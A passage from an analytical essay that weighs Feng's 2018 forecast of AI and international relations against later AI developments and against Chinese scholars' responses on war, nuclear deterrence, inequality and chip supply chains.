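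The letter is therefore evidence that skilled employees have bargaining power, not that there is an independent scientist community. They would lose much of that power if AI systems took over the core work of AI research, which is the letter's subject. Companies would need these employees less, and a threat to resign would have little effect.

### The age of narrow AI

By 2026 the leading AI systems were no longer narrow in Feng's sense. Developers train one model on text, code and images from many fields, and users apply it to tasks that nobody trained it for separately. Epoch AI has tested such models on PhD-level science, mathematics, chess puzzles, computer security and photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. On the furniture test, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

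The models still meet only part of Feng's definition of general AI. They can solve problems across domains, and they have passed a version of the Turing test. In Jones and Bergen (2025), judges chatted for five minutes with a human and a program at the same time, and picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. But AI has not replaced people in most routine jobs. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave its own office work to six models, including the two that lead its capability index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. Epoch AI is one small research organisation, so the result may not hold across the economy, but it shows that high test scores do not yet guarantee reliable work.

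Feng's three stages don't account for such systems, which can do a wide range of tasks but with uneven reliability. The forecast of a long age of narrow AI was wrong about the range of tasks AI could do. Whether it was also wrong about the arrival of human-level AI depends on how "human-level" is defined.

In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, meaning a system that can do the kinds of mental tasks that people typically can. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked about a much harder milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it comes this century, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, expected it in 2047.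 The White House forecast that Feng relied on, that general AI was several decades away, could still be right under that definition. Legg's company profits from confidence in AI, and the panel answered in April and May, before that autumn's models came out.

### What changes if AI is general

Feng's argument about inequality still holds without the assumption that AI is narrow, but some of the reasons for it change. Capital becomes more important. With narrow AI, a country could specialise, for instance by building the best system for reading medical scans with fewer chips than a superpower has. With general models, the same data centre can serve hospitals, banks, laboratories and the army, so a country that leads in compute leads in all of them.

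The weakest step in the paper's argument about jobs, the claim that new work would not replace the old, has also become stronger. People displaced by a weaving machine can move to office jobs, but a sufficiently general machine could learn those jobs too. The late-2026 models are not reliable enough for this to have happened widely, so the possibility is a reason to expect lasting unemployment rather than evidence of it.

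Specialised data is less of a barrier than it was. A small country without millions of legal documents can download a model already trained on a great deal of law and supply it with the local statutes. General models also weaken the idea that AI helps only the strong in war. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A poor state could afford many such attacks against a rich one, which has more computers to protect.

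Feng predicted that sovereign states would remain the most important actors in the age of narrow AI. That has held up so far, because states still control chips, borders and armies. But it is the part of the paper most at risk, because Feng gave no forecast for a world in which AI can do most of the work of officials, soldiers and researchers. The argument is little help in judging whether governments or the companies that supply the AI would be in charge in that world.

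## How Chinese scholars have used and answered the argument

The clearest Chinese response to the 2018 article came at the end of 2020, when Jia and Wang quoted it and rejected two of its claims about war. Other direct criticism is scarce. Other Chinese scholars have written about the same questions, and some of their conclusions contradict Feng's while others overlap with them, though an overlap doesn't show that one writer influenced another.

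### A young field

In the strategy article, Feng and Zhou listed the 2018 article among the main Chinese works on AI and international relations, alongside 2017 works by Dong Qingling and Pang Xun. The listing is less significant because Feng helped choose the works, and there were few to choose from in a field that Feng and Zhou themselves called young.

Jia and Wang describe a 2017 article in which Dong trained a neural network to predict terrorist attacks in India between 2010 and 2016. The predictions were close to what had happened. Dong used AI as a research tool, whereas Feng asked how AI would affect relations between states. Jia and Wang treat Dong's experiment as an exception to the other research on AI in international relations, which they found was qualitative and drew on a few cases. They warn that a famous case such as AlphaGo proves little about war.

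The strategy article also lists a national grant, number 18CGJ013, for a project called "International Relations in the Age of AI", the first half of the 2018 article's title. The grant shows that reviewers thought the subject worth funding, but it is little evidence of whether they agreed with Feng. China's National Social Science Fund later supported a similar project, number 21CGJ012, on AI and international security. One result was *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* (AI's challenges to international security and their governance), a survey of the debate by Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues (2023).

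It is unclear how many times scholars have cited the 2018 article. The 39 citations listed in one online index are for a different paper, by Feng and Lu Chuanying, on AI and national security.

### What Jia and Wang dispute

When they wrote their article, Jia taught at China Foreign Affairs University, whose journal had published Feng's, and Wang taught at Peking University. They cite Feng's article three times. Together with Feng and Zhou's citations, this gives four known pages:

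| Page of the 2018 article | Who cites it | What for |
|---|---|---|
| 129 | Feng and Zhou | AI as a "creative partner" |
| 139 | Jia and Wang, twice | AI's effect on war; casualties falling almost to zero |
| 141 | Jia and Wang | AI's effect on the reliability of nuclear weapons |
| 141–142 | Feng and Zhou | A more unequal world |

The first citation of page 139 only lists Feng among Chinese writers who expect AI to make war more autonomous. Jia and Wang think these writers are right about the general direction. The second citation quotes Feng's claim that intelligent weapons will separate people from weapons and bring the actual casualty rate "infinitely close to 0". The quotation shows that *Foreign Affairs Review* printed this claim, which also appears in the English article.

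Jia and Wang reply that the claim may come true in the long run, but that neither the facts nor basic military knowledge supports it yet. They also find Feng's picture of war too simple. By their analysis, swarms of small drones cannot replace aircraft carriers, airfields or large radars, because a small drone has limited range and power. An enemy will therefore still attack these targets, and a carrier has thousands of people aboard. The war in Ukraine has so far supported Jia and Wang. Both sides have used huge numbers of drones, and hundreds of thousands of soldiers have been killed or wounded. Most of those drones had human pilots, so the war is weaker evidence about fully autonomous weapons.

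Jia and Wang cite page 141 of Feng's paper for the view that AI may directly affect how reliably a state can use nuclear weapons. They disagree, arguing that AI would make little difference as long as a country can still retaliate after being attacked, which depends on whether its missiles survive and get through the enemy's defences.

Their reasons are mainly physical. Drones with conventional explosives cannot destroy a hardened missile silo. They would also struggle to find every mobile launcher hidden in mountain tunnels, and a limited number of underwater drones could not find every missile submarine in the ocean. AI can analyse only the signals that a radar receives. In missile defence, AI may identify an incoming warhead sooner, but it does not make the interceptor faster or cheaper.

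This is a good argument against the idea that AI will soon make nuclear weapons useless. It is less reassuring for a country with a small arsenal, because an attacker who finds most of its launchers may hope to intercept the remaining missiles. Jia and Wang point out that China kept a far smaller arsenal than the United States, with an estimated 290 warheads in 2019, and infer that China trusted its weapons to survive. China has since roughly doubled that number, which weakens the inference.

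### Does AI make war between great powers less likely?

Jia and Wang go further and argue that AI helps keep the peace between the United States and China. They call AI an "enabler", a technology that improves existing forces without creating a new kind of war. AI makes individual weapons better and cheaper, and lets them work as a network with no single centre, so the rest can continue when some are lost. It also speeds up the cycle in which a force observes the enemy, interprets what it sees, decides and acts.

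Jia and Wang illustrate cost with fighter pilots, who each take about five years and $3 million to $11 million to train. In 2016 ALPHA, an American air-combat program that could run on a $35 computer, beat experienced pilots in simulation. Copying such a program removes the need to train another pilot, as Feng also observed, but the aircraft still needs an engine, sensors and weapons. Jia and Wang therefore expect limited savings in money and larger savings in time.

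They think these improvements will help attackers more than defenders for some time. Each side will become better at destroying the other's airfields, radars and command centres, which will remain vulnerable. Both governments know that a war would quickly wreck their forces, so they have a stronger reason to avoid one.

The same facts could make war more likely. If each side can destroy the other's airfields in an hour, each has a reason to strike first in a crisis, because it may lose its own airfields if it waits. Nuclear deterrence avoids this problem because enough weapons survive a first strike to retaliate. Jia and Wang raise the distant possibility that drone swarms could give conventional forces a similar ability. Until then, their argument depends on both governments believing that even a successful first strike would do their own side too much harm. They also acknowledge that a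 conventional attack could escalate by accident if it threatened nuclear forces.

Huang is less optimistic about peace than Feng but also thinks that AI cannot yet overturn the military balance between the great powers. Huang's article, which does not cite Feng, covers only about ten years and, like Feng's, only narrow AI. Huang argues that the best armies will combine people and machines, because AI surpasses people in games with complete information and fixed rules, and war has neither. Libratus's success at poker suggests that hidden information is not a decisive obstacle, so the lack of fixed rules is a better objection to Feng's description of war as a relatively closed field.

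Huang also claims that greater accuracy hardly matters for a nuclear weapon, because an error of a kilometre makes no essential difference. That is true for a large city, but a warhead that lands a kilometre from a hardened silo may leave the missile inside usable, so accuracy matters a great deal to a country that hopes to disarm its enemy. Jia and Wang's argument about hidden launchers and submarines is stronger because it doesn't rely on Huang's claim.

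Neither article refutes Feng's thesis about inequality. Jia and Wang apply their conclusion about peace to China and the United States, which they say lead in AI and already have the advanced forces that AI improves. A small country without such forces gets no comparable deterrent. Huang expects weak states to want nuclear weapons more as a result. Acquiring them would be very dangerous, though it would narrow one gap with strong states.

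### An "intelligence gap"

Huang comes closest to Feng's main thesis. Huang predicts that an "intelligence gap" (智能鸿沟) will become a new source of inequality in world politics. Countries need a lot of money and many skilled people to develop chips, algorithms and data, and the technology improves so quickly that the winner may take everything. Countries that fall behind would be at a disadvantage in politics and culture as well as in trade and war.

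For the economic side, Huang uses a forecast by the consulting firm PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030:

| Region | Forecast gain in 2030 | Share of the region's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| China | $7 trillion | 26.4% |
| North America | $3.7 trillion | 14.5% |
| Africa, Oceania and less developed Asia | $1.2 trillion | 5.6% |
| Latin America | $0.5 trillion | 5.4% |

China and North America would receive about 68% of the total. Every region becomes richer in this forecast, but the gaps grow. However, this is only a 2017 projection, and China's large gain depends on how quickly Chinese firms adopt AI.

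Like Feng, Huang worries about countries that rely on cheap labour, and even warns that some could face disaster. But Feng attributes the danger mainly to the technology and who owns it, while Huang blames global capitalism. Huang argues that machines let the rich produce more goods while the poor cannot afford to buy them, and that AI makes this old problem worse. Huang therefore thinks China's socialist system could handle unemployment better than the American one.

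Huang also predicted a severe world economic crisis in about 2027, assuming that such crises return roughly every ten years. The pandemic had already caused a deep recession in 2020, so that timetable was a poor guide, although a crisis in 2027 remains possible.

Feng mainly fears firms that own data and advanced technology, whereas Huang is more concerned about banks and speculators. Huang gives the example of a fibre-optic cable that cut communication time between the Chicago and New York markets by three milliseconds, which helped traders profit from tiny differences in time. Huang fears that financiers will use AI to take wealth from weaker countries and then use the state to protect their profits. Huang's argument adds a cause of inequality that Feng's English article mentions only indirectly, but the cable example does not by itself show how much a poor country loses.

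Zhu and colleagues are more doubtful that a lead will last. They point out that AI has both civilian and military uses and spreads easily, so a country may spend heavily on an advantage it soon loses. This agrees with Feng and Zhou's account of diffusion and conflicts with Huang's idea that the winner takes all. Both views can be partly right, because software is much easier to copy than the factories and computing centres behind it.

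The 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia shows why diffusion matters. Zhu and colleagues describe how Azerbaijan used several types of drone to gain control of the fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh after its ground attack stalled. Azerbaijan was not a leader in AI and had bought most of its drones from Turkey and Israel. A country can therefore gain a military advantage over its neighbour without developing the technology itself, though it needs money and a willing supplier.

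Zhu and colleagues also include the view that armies may adopt AI slowly. In one American example, preparing an application for a new system took two weeks, but sharing the necessary data took six months, and getting other departments to agree took another six months to a year. If the leading armies move this slowly, others have more time to catch up. But approval may become much quicker in wartime, so slow adoption does little to protect a country that expects to be attacked.

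### Rivals who need each other

Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, accepts much of what Feng expected but reaches a different conclusion about great powers. In *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* (Beyond the "Thucydides trap"?), Cai (2025) asks whether AI makes war between China and the United States more likely. The political scientist Graham Allison uses "Thucydides trap" to mean the danger of war when a rising power frightens an established one.

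Cai Cuihong argues that AI strengthens states and so intensifies their rivalry. For example, the Pentagon's Project Maven raised the number of targets its analysts could identify from about 30 an hour to 80. Feng lacked this kind of evidence in 2018, though it measures speed and doesn't show how many of the targets were correct. Cai shares Feng's view that autonomous weapons reduce an army's own casualties and make it politically easier to use force. But Cai expects cheap drones to help middle powers challenge traditional military powers, while Feng expected them mainly to help the strong.

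Cai thinks three kinds of dependence restrain the rivalry between China and the United States: shared supply chains, common security risks, and cooperation among researchers. The chip supply chain is the clearest case. American companies lead in design and software, the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, Japan supplies materials and equipment, and South Korea and Taiwan make the chips. China is the largest market. No country can do all of this alone, so a complete break would hurt all of them. Cai calls this restrained rivalry "symbiotic competition" (共生性竞争).

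Dependence restrains a government only if breaking it would hurt that government too. Cai reports that the United States and its allies control more than 90% of the supply of advanced chipmaking equipment, and Washington has used that position to limit what China can buy. Huawei responded by developing its own AI chips. Each restriction gives China another reason to become independent, so the restraint Cai describes could weaken as restrictions accumulate.

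It also does little for countries outside the chain. The Dutch can bargain because everyone needs their machines, but a poor country that makes no essential part has nothing similar to withhold. China and the United States could avoid war and still leave most other countries further behind. Cai, like Feng, mainly advises China, and recommends that it build up its own technology while taking part in international rules and cooperation.

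### Companies, scientists and ordinary people

Feng predicted that companies would become legal actors in world politics. Cai Cuihong is more cautious, describing large technology firms as "quasi-sovereign" because they control services that governments need. One example is the software company Palantir, which in 2025 signed an agreement with the US Army worth up to $10 billion. Cai expects states and their own companies to compete together against other states and companies. This expectation fits Palantir better than Feng's idea of independent corporate powers, since Palantir gained its influence by working for the American government.

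Feng expected scientists to help build a global consensus, and Zhu and colleagues give them a similar role. They describe researchers as a "knowledge community" whose shared beliefs can slow the development of dangerous weapons, and they cite the Google employees who opposed Project Maven. But they also make a useful correction to Feng: they expect nationalism and money to divide this community, because some researchers will want to help their own country's armed forces.

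Tang and Pang, both professors at Peking University, criticise the discipline's habit of treating states as purely rational actors, an assumption more basic than any of these forecasts. Feng and Zhou had listed Pang and one other scholar beside Feng in 2018. To bring people back into the discipline, Tang and Pang draw on two ideas from Chinese thought, *ren* (仁, humaneness) and *zhi* (智, intelligence), which they regard as the two key sides of human nature. They call AI "humanlike but not human" because it has no inner experience of either.

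Feng also thought that AI would force scholars to reconsider their theories, but wanted to know how it would change states, companies and the rules between them. Feng saw uncertainty mostly as a problem that AI could reduce, whereas Tang and Pang think that it comes from human free will and that a theory that removes it leaves out part of its subject.

Their approach would also change how scholars judge inequality. Suppose AI helps Bangladesh's economy grow faster than Germany's but puts a million garment workers there out of work. The gap between the two countries narrows, while many people in the poorer one are worse off. Feng discusses workers with low pay and little education, but the power gap is a comparison between states, so it wouldn't reflect the garment workers' losses.
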